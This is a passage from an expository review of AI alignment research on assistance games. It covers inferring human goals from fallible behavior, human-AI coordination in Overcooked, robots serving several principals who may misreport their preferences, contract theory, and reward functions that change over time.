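| Waits for her answer, then makes the pie | 9 | 11 |
| Makes the dough, asks, then finishes the pie | 6 | 14 |

The learn-first robot does not act until it has learned its reward function, so it waits for the user's answer. The assistant can start with the dough, which every pie needs, and leave the filling until she can answer. It does as well as a robot that knew from the start which filling she wanted.

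Assistance also lets the robot ask only when the answer matters. Suppose the milk is sour one morning in ten, and the robot thinks Ines is equally likely to want it thrown out or kept for pancakes. A wrong guess loses 4 points and a question loses 1. On average, the robot would lose 1 point a morning if it always asked before opening the carton, and 0.2 if it never asked. If it opened the carton first and asked only when the milk was sour, it would lose 0.1. A household involves hundreds of such questions, and nobody would want to answer them all in advance.

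Designers can narrow the gap by alternating between collecting feedback and retraining. But between rounds, the machine treats its current estimate as final, so it has no reason to save the cherries in case Ines wants a cherry pie. Laidlaw and colleagues see a related limitation in code-completion tools, which predict what the user will do next when they should complement what she does.

An assistant with a correct model never does worse than a learn-first robot, because it can always choose to learn everything first. The main drawback Shah and his co-authors give is that the computation is harder. A learn-first system can use ordinary reinforcement learning once it has a reward function, while an assistant has to solve a POMDP in which the reward stays hidden. AssistanceZero later managed this for a large but well-defined building task.

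An assistant also needs a more complete model of the person than a learn-first robot, which has to predict how her feedback depends on what she wants. The kitchen robot also has to predict when she will be free and whether she will answer. If it expects her in three steps but she is out all afternoon, the dough will dry out.

It is also unclear how to get this behavior from a large neural network. Most of the training takes place before any user is present, so the finished network would itself have to remain uncertain about what its user wants and learn from what the user does. A designer can build this into an explicit planner, but nobody knows how to guarantee it in a trained network. For such systems, assistance games may be more useful for describing how a machine should behave with its user than for training it.

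## Models of fallible people, and tests with real ones

An assistant that infers people's goals from their behavior needs a model of how goals lead to behavior. Most of CHAI's models use the Boltzmann formula, which allows for random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic. People underestimate how long work will take, and they often choose a small reward now over a larger one later. A robot that tries to learn both a person's biases and her goals cannot use her behavior alone to tell them apart.

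### Two explanations for a cup of coffee

Suppose Ines makes coffee every morning. Two accounts of her behavior fit equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she makes |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee 2, tea 1, neither 0 | Always the best option | Coffee |
| Coffee −2, tea −1, neither 0 | Always the worst option | Coffee |

Whatever drinks are available, the theory that Ines likes coffee and picks what she likes makes the same predictions as the theory that she hates coffee and reliably picks what she hates, though nobody would believe the second. If the coffee runs out, both predict that she will choose tea.

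Armstrong and Mindermann, at the University of Oxford, proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They call the rule that turns a person's reward function R into her behavior π a planner, p, so that p(R) = π. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, such as one that produces π whatever R is. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in 2000 arises even with perfectly rational people, and a robot can reduce it by watching them in more environments. When the planner is also unknown, more watching need not help. Whatever the robot then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

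Choosing the simplest explanation does not pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the two accounts of Ines are about equally simple. Other bad explanations are simpler than the truth because they need little more than a description of her behavior. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that whatever she does is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0.

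A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic explanation longer than the bad ones. They present this last step as a conjecture, and their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

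They conclude that a robot needs some assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation. People read one another's goals fairly well, so they presumably share such assumptions. One such assumption is the Boltzmann formula, in which people are more likely to choose better options. This rules out the perverse account of Ines. CHAI's researchers still had to find out which assumptions work and how much harm the wrong ones do.

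### Learning the biases from data

A student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expect it to take two weeks and finish late. A robot that allows only for random mistakes can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. Designers could program in her tendency to underestimate, but only if they already knew about it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried instead to have a neural network learn how a person plans.

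They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the robot already knows her goals in some of the tasks or that her planning is close to optimal. When some goals were known, the network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations and used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. When none were known, the network first learned to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

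The demonstrators were programs moving around 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal, and five had biases such as shortsightedness, overconfidence or an excessive preference for nearby rewards. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a robot would earn by acting on the rewards it had inferred.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
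|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner, some goals known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns the planner, no goals known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes a nearly optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal behavior, the network with no known goals earned 2.6% of the maximum reward. Without an assumption to separate goals from biases, the network could fit the behavior and still get the rewards wrong, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

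Shah and colleagues nonetheless considered the results mixed, because the network planned imprecisely. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1%, while the two learning methods earned about 87%. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, but their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did far worse than the learned planners, though it would presumably have done better if it had allowed for noise.

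A person's bias can even help a robot learn what she wants, if the robot knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards near it are worth, so the robot learns nothing about those rewards from her path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the robot learns which one she prefers.

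### Similar options

The Boltzmann formula also has a flaw unrelated to biases. Suppose two equally good routes lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a probability of 50%. If two more routes almost identical to the right-hand one become available, the probability of going left falls to 25%, although the person still faces essentially the same choice. This matters for robots because an arm can follow endless slight variations of the same path, and some kinds of path have many more variations than others.

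Bobu and colleagues corrected the formula by dividing each option's weight by the number of options like it:

P(ξ) ∝ e^(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s measures how similar the features of two paths are. Three nearly identical routes then share roughly the weight of one.

Bobu and colleagues tested the correction online with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw a single good route on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw one good route on the left and three on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, and the corrected formula predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. The second group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half. This makes the result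 better evidence against the Boltzmann formula than for its replacement. They also report that the correction made inference more accurate in simulations and learning from demonstrations more robust on a robot arm.

### Expecting a teacher

All of these models describe someone pursuing her own goal, but in an assistance game she may also be teaching. The 2016 solution assumed that she does this perfectly and agrees on a policy with the robot beforehand. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced this ideal player with a fallible teacher:

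P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

Q is the reward the team can expect if she takes action a^H when the robot's belief is b. An action that corrects a mistaken belief has a higher Q, so she is more likely to choose it. The problem is circular because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues work backward from the end of the game, and at each step they find a way for her to act and a way for the robot to interpret her action that are consistent with each other.

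In their kitchen example, a human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. In the second round she waits. A robot that expects teaching infers that she wants soup, since she would have added spinach to signal a salad. A robot that doesn't expect teaching sees the same actions and fails to work out the recipe. With four possible recipes, the teams succeeded this often:

| Simulated human | No teaching, and robot expects none | Teaching, and robot expects it |
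|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In every case the human was a program that behaved exactly as the robot expected. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens if the robot expects the human to teach it and the human doesn't.

Suppose a robot is trying to infer whether people may walk on the grass. It starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, whereas a teacher would cross the grass to show that it is allowed. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden, while a robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain. If the person was simply walking somewhere, that certainty is unjustified, and no later observation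 can undo it.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as harmful as the opposite one in any game with a shared payoff. Write H₀ for a literal human, H₁ for a teaching one, R₀ for the robot that responds best to H₀, and R₁ for the robot that responds best to H₁. Then the payoffs U satisfy

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The two outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the kind of human it was designed for. The middle one holds even if the person teaches imperfectly, because she teaches only if this helps the literal robot or at least does no harm.

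They then tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and co-authors, in which 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, moved around a grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colors was either safe or subtracted 2 points. Participants earned two cents a point. Some were also told that another person would learn from their path and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The robots had to work out which colors were safe.

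As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. With simulated teachers, the robot that expected teaching did better, so the problem was its model of how people teach.

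Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the teaching model better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the result with real people, who must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a better predictive model can be worse at inferring goals. Its extra accuracy may come from actions that already reveal the goal, while a less accurate model happens to interpret ambiguous actions better. In the example, the more predictive model gives the true goals a joint probability of 1/8, and the less predictive one gives them 4/27. (The paper prints the second figure with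 a wrong exponent, but the conclusion still holds.) They suggest building robots that are easier to teach rather than robots that rely on skilled teaching.

### Someone who is still finding out

A teacher has to know what she wants, but people often learn this by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) stud 
ies how a robot can help someone who is still learning what she wants. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards she doesn't know. Suppose Ines has bought four new blends of coffee. Each morning she asks for one, the robot decides which to make, and she finds out how good it is. The robot sees her requests but never learns directly whether she liked the coffee.

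If she already knew her favorite and only sometimes asked for another, the robot could serve whichever blend she had requested most often and make only a limited number of mistakes, however long this went on. If she is still learning, the same rule can leave them stuck with a worse blend forever, because she never tastes enough of the others. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this if she asks most often for the blend that has been best so far. The robot keeps serving every blend at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise serves the one she has requested most often.

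They also trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds, where each choice gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows the change in total reward compared with having no robot.

| How the person learns | Robot has the right model of her learning | Robot assumes she knows her favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
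| Repeats a choice after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot with the right model made things worse only for the person who hardly needed help, which Chan and colleagues attributed to their approximate training method. The person who switches after every failure learns poorly alone because she abandons a good blend after one bad cup. But the robot can tell from her next request exactly whether she liked the last cup, so it can do the learning for her. With its help, she lost an average of 3.5 points relative to always having the best option, slightly more than the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted learner. Across the strategies they tried, people whose early choices revealed more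 about the best option did better with help (r = −0.82 between information and loss).

The robot also needs an accurate model of how the person learns. Chan and colleagues found that help designed for a nearly optimal learner reduced the reward of almost every other kind of simulated person. They tested no real people, and the value of each option did not change during their experiments.

### Noticing that no goal fits

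A person may also want something the robot's model leaves out. In the 2017 tests of obedience, a robot whose model could not explain its orders kept obeying them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) addresses the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations or from pushes on the arm. A robot that tracks its uncertainty usually estimates only which of its candidate goals is right. In this paper, the robot also estimates how well any of those goals explains what the person did, and it learns less from actions that they all explain badly.

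For example, if Ines pushes the arm sideways to keep it away from her laptop and the robot's model includes only height and speed, no weights on those two features will explain the push. An ordinary learner would still change its weights to fit, while the more careful robot would largely leave them unchanged. It doesn't have to decide whether she slipped or cares about something it can't represent, because either way the push reveals little about height and speed. It still doesn't learn about the laptop. The researchers demonstrated the method on an arm with seven joints.

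### Cooking with a stranger

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues asked whether a model of human behavior helps when both players already know the goal. Programs had by then beaten human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft after training mainly through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Training without human opponents did little to hurt their performance.

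Carroll and colleagues thought this was because the games were competitive, so an opponent's mistakes helped the program. In one of their small examples, a program chooses between two moves on the assumption that its opponent will play perfectly, and takes the one that guarantees 3 points. When the opponent makes a mistake, the program gets 7. In a cooperative version, the program makes the same assumption about its partner and picks the move that could bring both of them 8 points. When the partner makes a mistake, they get 1.

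To test this, they built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it for 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps. They used five kitchens, each of which made cooperation difficult in a different way.

| Kitchen | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
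| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must move around a ring without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around |

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a program on each half to imitate human play. They had their agent practice with one program, then tested it with the other, which stood in for a person.

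The researchers compared four learning agents. One trained by self-play, and another trained in a small population of agents that all learned together. A third started with self-play and then trained increasingly with an agent that imitated humans. The fourth was that imitator. The first two scored very well with partners like themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled even to match the imitator. The third agent did much better with the simulated person. It came closer to the score of an agent trained with that same test partner, which was roughly the best possible. Human mistakes alone therefore do not explain why self-play did badly, since the third agent could do well with the same fallible partner.

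Carroll and colleagues also tried agents that searched ahead for the best plan, in the two kitchens where this was fast enough. A planner designed for a partner who follows the best joint plan did well with a copy of itself but badly with the simulated person, who moved more slowly than planned. Giving the planner an exact model of that person fixed this. But a planner that relied on the other imitator often got stuck repeating the same moves until the game ended, even though this moderately wrong model had been good enough for the learning agent. The loop continued because the researchers had removed all randomness from both players to make the search manageable.

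### Sixty people in the kitchen

They then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with an agent trained by self-play, by population training, or with a human model. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage was significant over self-play (p = .01) and over population training (p < .01). In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

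The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and it depended partly on which games counted. After inspecting the recordings, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games because the recording was broken or the person was not really cooking. Many people had mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. With the uncooperative games included, the agent with the human model was still significantly better than the one from the population, but its advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). Excluding people who refuse to cooperate is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but real users also test machines, and the researchers chose what to exclude after seeing the data.

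Carroll and colleagues describe some of the agents' habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot. It waited for the person to serve soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it acted as if traffic would move in one direction and kept colliding with anyone who came the other way until that person gave up. The agent trained with a human model used both pots. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the soup, but it usually adapted to the person's choice of route for onions.

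People also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone stood in the way, and people could learn to keep clear of it. This helped the self-play agents more than the agent trained with a human model, because their habits took more getting used to, and it probably explains part of the smaller gap with real people. The simulated person could not adapt, so the agent trained with a human model had never learned to take advantage of a partner who does. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitator was also a poor model of human play, and the agent trained with it gained less.

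The agent's advantage may instead have come from the imitator behaving more randomly than a self-play partner, which could have taught the agent to cope with more situations whether or not the imitator resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should have had the same benefit and did not. But that population had only three agents, all with the same kind of network. The researchers accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data, and they proposed training one agent for many kitchens.

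### Overcooked as a benchmark

Later researchers have put much of their effort into that possibility, usually under the name zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner the agent has never trained with. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners, produced by self-play, with varied environments. It reports that its agents do better than earlier methods when paired with simulated people in the original five kitchens, and it also tests them with real people in two of those kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposes its agents to varied partners that play suboptimally, and finds that this helps with people too. If such methods keep working, an agent may need less knowledge of how people in particular behave than Carroll and colleagues supposed, though it would still need practice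 with partners unlike itself.

The tests have also become more detailed. The state-blocking paper counts collisions per delivered soup as well as points, because a team can score well while the person keeps stepping aside. In *CooT* (2025), each participant plays with seven different agents in each of three kitchens, so the researchers can compare how the same person does with different agents, whereas Carroll and colleagues could only compare across people. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes teams of three and leaves out kitchens where a skilled agent could score well by working alone, since a high score there might reflect fast cooking more than cooperation.

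Researchers now also use Overcooked to test general-purpose models that were not trained on the game. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses a short version to test models that take in images and text. *DuoCook* (2026) is a visual planning benchmark inspired by the game. Its developers used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to help build the maps.

Many of these studies still replace people with models that imitate recorded human play. This is inexpensive and lets researchers repeat a test exactly, but an agent can improve its score by adapting to the model's peculiarities, a weakness that Carroll and colleagues found in two of their kitchens. Tests with people guard against this, although the scores also depend on each participant's experience with the game.

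### Goals chosen by the experimenter

Everyone in Overcooked knows that the aim is to serve soup, so the agent only has to predict how its partner will do it. In the Minecraft study of 2025, the assistant also had to work out the goal, but the experimenters had chosen the house. Experimenters also chose the path in the robot arm study and the safe colors in the grid study. Researchers set the goal themselves because they need a correct answer to score the robot's guess against, and they cannot get one from behavior alone. Bobu and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their study of routes by letting people choose freely and using one group's choices to predict another's, without knowing exactly what anyone wanted.

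An assigned goal is clear, complete and unlikely to change within a few minutes, so a person who has one is much easier to model than someone trying out blends of coffee, let alone someone deciding whether to emigrate. Small experiments are therefore more informative when a model fails. If a model of teaching is wrong about people paid to teach three colors, it is risky to rely on it in a home, but a model that succeeds at this task may still fail on harder problems.

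Researchers can afford to test dozens of strangers online, who know nothing of the theory and are more varied than a laboratory's own students. But these participants play with an agent for only a few minutes, and some would rather try to break it than earn points with it. Someone who played with the self-play agent for a month might learn all its habits and score nearly as well with it as with the more adaptable agent. Researchers could not tell from the score that the person had done most of the adapting.

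## Serving several people, and people who change

Suppose Ines takes in a flatmate, Omar, and they share the robot. In the one-person assistance game, the robot had a single payoff to serve, and the person had every reason to help the robot learn it. Now the robot has two principals, meaning people on whose behalf it acts. They will sometimes want different things, so the robot needs a way to weigh one person's wants against the other's. Each may also try to mislead the robot, and they may disagree about facts as well as preferences.

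### Fixed weights, and a bet on a cake

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the principals agree about how likely each outcome is under every policy, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change:

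w₁E[U₁] + w₂E[U₂]

The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. The robot cannot work them out by watching Ines and Omar either, because it cannot tell from someone's choices alone how strong their preferences are.

Critch and Russell show that fixed weights fail when the principals disagree about facts. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

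| Robot's policy | Average Alice expects | Average Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give Alice all of it | 30 | 0 |
| Give Alice all of it if red, Bob all of it if green | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the last policy to splitting, but no fixed weights can produce it. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her weight is higher or lower than that, the same person gets the whole cake whatever its color. A Pareto-optimal robot instead maximizes

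w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o]

where P₁(o) is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, and E₁ is an average taken according to her beliefs. Suppose the weights start out equal. A red cake multiplies Alice's by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she now has 90% of the total. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20. If each had been only 60% sure, the scores would be 18 and 20, and the robot would split the cake.

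The proof treats the weights as probabilities. A Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities the two principals expect before the robot has observed anything. That sum is also the value of a single POMDP in which a hidden, weighted coin toss decides whether the world works as Alice believes and the reward is her utility, or works as Bob believes and the reward is his. The robot uses each observation to update its beliefs about the coin toss by Bayes' rule.

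The weights can keep changing for as long as the robot works. If Ines thinks the grocery delivery is late on 60% of days and Omar thinks 40%, each late delivery multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.5. If they start with equal weights, she has 88% of the total after five late deliveries in a row.

Alice and Bob each expect to gain from the bet, but they can't both be right. Whatever the cake's color, they get a total of 30 from it under the bet and 40 if they split it. The bet is better only if each person's gain is judged by that person's own prediction. Someone with poor information could also end up with almost no say over a machine that serves them for years. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They also note that the loser must still be willing to uphold the agreement after the implicit bet is settled.

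They suggest that families might share domestic robots this way, and that companies or nations might share a security system. Critch's main motive was to make shared ownership attractive enough that nations would not race to build rival military systems. He had written the first version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), while at MIRI. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell added a simple agent of this kind and tested it in a simple environment.

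### Why people would mislead the robot

All this assumes that the robot knows what each person wants. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a workshop paper from July, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) asked how the robot could find out. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extended the paper in December under the same main title. In their game, the robot maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs, while each person cares only about their own.

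Suppose the robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that Ines and Omar choose while it watches. Ines chooses the 20°C she wants. If Omar chooses the 24°C he wants, he gets 22°C, but if he chooses 28°C, he gets 24°C. A widely used family of IRL algorithms matches the average features of all the demonstrations, so exaggeration works on them too. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the most effective false demonstration, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent cheating. They compare this manipulation with what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters sent it extreme messages, which led it to make racist comments within a day.

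Serving several people takes more than averaging their preferences. In 1978, Allan Gibbard published a theorem about methods of group choice in which each person has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. Any such method must limit the possible outcomes to two, let one person make the choice, or randomly mix methods of these two kinds. Economists have found exceptions, for example when payments are allowed, but Fickinger and colleagues wanted a method that needed none.

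Their solution is to have people do some of the work themselves. Suppose a third flatmate, Priya, moves in, and each of the three cooks their own lunch while the robot watches. The robot then makes the most popular dish for everyone's dinner, choosing at random if there is a tie. Omar rates curry 3, pasta 2 and soup 0, and he knows that Priya is making pasta and Ines is making soup.

| Omar cooks | Dinner | Average value of dinner to him | Value of his lunch to him |
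|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | Any of the three, at random | 1.67 | 3 |
| Pasta | Pasta | 2 | 2 |

If only dinner mattered to him, Omar would pretend to prefer pasta. But he has to eat the lunch he cooks, and if lunch counts for more than a third as much as dinner, he does better to cook curry. In general, person i chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximizes

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(τ_R)]

τ_R is what the robot does after watching everyone, and β here measures how much people's own work matters to them relative to the robot's. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, nobody gains by misleading the robot when β is greater than M. A false demonstration loses at least β, and the robot's response cannot bring more than M in return. (The paper defines M as the limit for a single step, but for longer tasks it has to be the limit for the whole task.) If rewards need not be whole numbers, the condition is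 β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and a worse one. Someone who barely prefers curry to pasta loses almost nothing by pretending, so β has to be very large to guarantee honesty.

A smaller β still reduces the incentive to vote strategically. With three voters, three options and the voting rule from the dinner example, raising β from 0 to 1 cuts the share of possible preferences that give a person some reason to vote strategically from one-third to one-ninth. But in a test on a grid, the strategic person had an incentive to be honest only when β was above 100. At that level, people have to do so much of the work themselves that they get little assistance. The method also learns nothing from people who can't do the work, such as a child or someone who is ill.

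Even honest demonstrations may not show the robot which option has the highest total value. Suppose Ines values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Omar values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each demonstrates their favorite, worth 0.6 in total, so the robot never sees the compromise worth 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people choose repeatedly but rewarding each person only the first time they pick each option, which encourages them to reveal their second and third choices. This guarantees a total within some factor of the best possible, but the factor grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

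### Reward functions as contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied the contracts people use when they get others to act for them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, then a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California, argue that a reward function resembles such a contract.

A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Real contracts don't, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of what matters. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want designers to expect and plan for these gaps instead of treating them as bad engineering.

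Contract theory suggests that a more precise reward can lead to worse results. A school that pays teachers by their students' test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, a designer who cannot measure how considerately a self-driving car treats other drivers may get better results by weakening the car's reward for speed. The same effect later appeared in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content recommender.

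The legal side of the comparison matters more to their argument. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Although the contract doesn't mention vases, she walks around it because the law and local custom supply terms that the parties left out. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for each box it carries has no such terms to guide it.

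Adding a rule such as "don't break vases" or "change as little as possible" would not be enough. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking a vase to deliver them is acceptable, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that machines learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and count the predicted condemnation as a loss. They consider this a different research program from learning preferences, because norms emerge from a group and can't be reduced to what any one member prefers.

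They give no algorithm and present the need for such outside norms as a conjecture. A machine that could read a community's norms perfectly would also read the cruel ones, so someone would still have to decide which to follow. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract analogy to language models and says its specific implications for them remain underexplored.

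### What pointless rules are good for

Many norms have no obvious use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example comes from research on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot learning to make arrows might reasonably skip the smoke and choose bright feathers. But the one man who makes his arrows differently is mocked for it and does not socialize with the rest of the village.

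To see why groups might keep such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, an outsider may break a rule against one agent while another agent stands by. The outsider complies if the bystander punishes violations. With an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not, while with a silly rule nothing is at stake. Agents who punish violations lose a little in every interaction to signal that they do. Ignoring that loss, staying in the group is worthwhile if more than half of its members are punishers. Agents who no longer expect to benefit leave for good.

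Silly rules give agents more chances to see who punishes. If 90% of the rules are silly, an agent sees ten bystanders for every important interaction. The extra observations matter most to an agent who is unsure. Suppose two agents both estimate that 60% of the group are punishers, one from 50 observations and the other from the equivalent of two. After one bystander who doesn't punish, the first agent's estimate falls to 59% and the second's to 40%.

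The researchers ran 1,000 groups in each of three situations.

| Situation | Actual punishers | Agents' beliefs | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | Accurate and confident | As signaling gets more expensive, more groups shrink or collapse |
| False alarm | 60% | Uncertain | More groups survive, if signaling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | Uncertain | Groups collapse sooner, if signaling is cheap |

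After a false alarm, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized. Collapsing sooner is an advantage when a group no longer protects its members, because they are better off outside it.

These results depend on the assumption that the same agents punish every kind of violation. If the neighbors who enforce a dress code are not the ones who would stop a thief, its enforcement is much weaker evidence of whether the street is safe.

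Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine learning rules by observation should expect silly rules to vary from place to place for no reason, while important ones are likely to vary only when something causes them to. They also conclude that when the machine cannot follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. They leave open whether many machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would make it harder for people to tell whether the important rules still hold.

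*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applied the idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 silly norms to test whether language models can learn a community's rules from its interactions alone. One such norm might be to write more than 400 words. Because these norms are arbitrary, a model that follows them must have learned them during the test, not in training.

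### Preferences that the machine can change

The basic assistance game keeps the person's goal θ fixed, which Russell acknowledged is an idealization. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) relaxed a related assumption of IRL, that people keep acting the same way while the robot watches. But people act differently as they learn about a new task, even if their goal stays the same.

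It is harder to know what a machine should do when a person's goals change, especially if the machine can cause the change. Micah Carroll, first author of the Overcooked study, and his co-authors address this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They extend the MDP to a Dynamic Reward MDP, which has a family of reward functions R_θ. The person's θ can change over time, and the machine's actions can influence it. The same event can therefore be good according to her current reward function but bad according to a later one.

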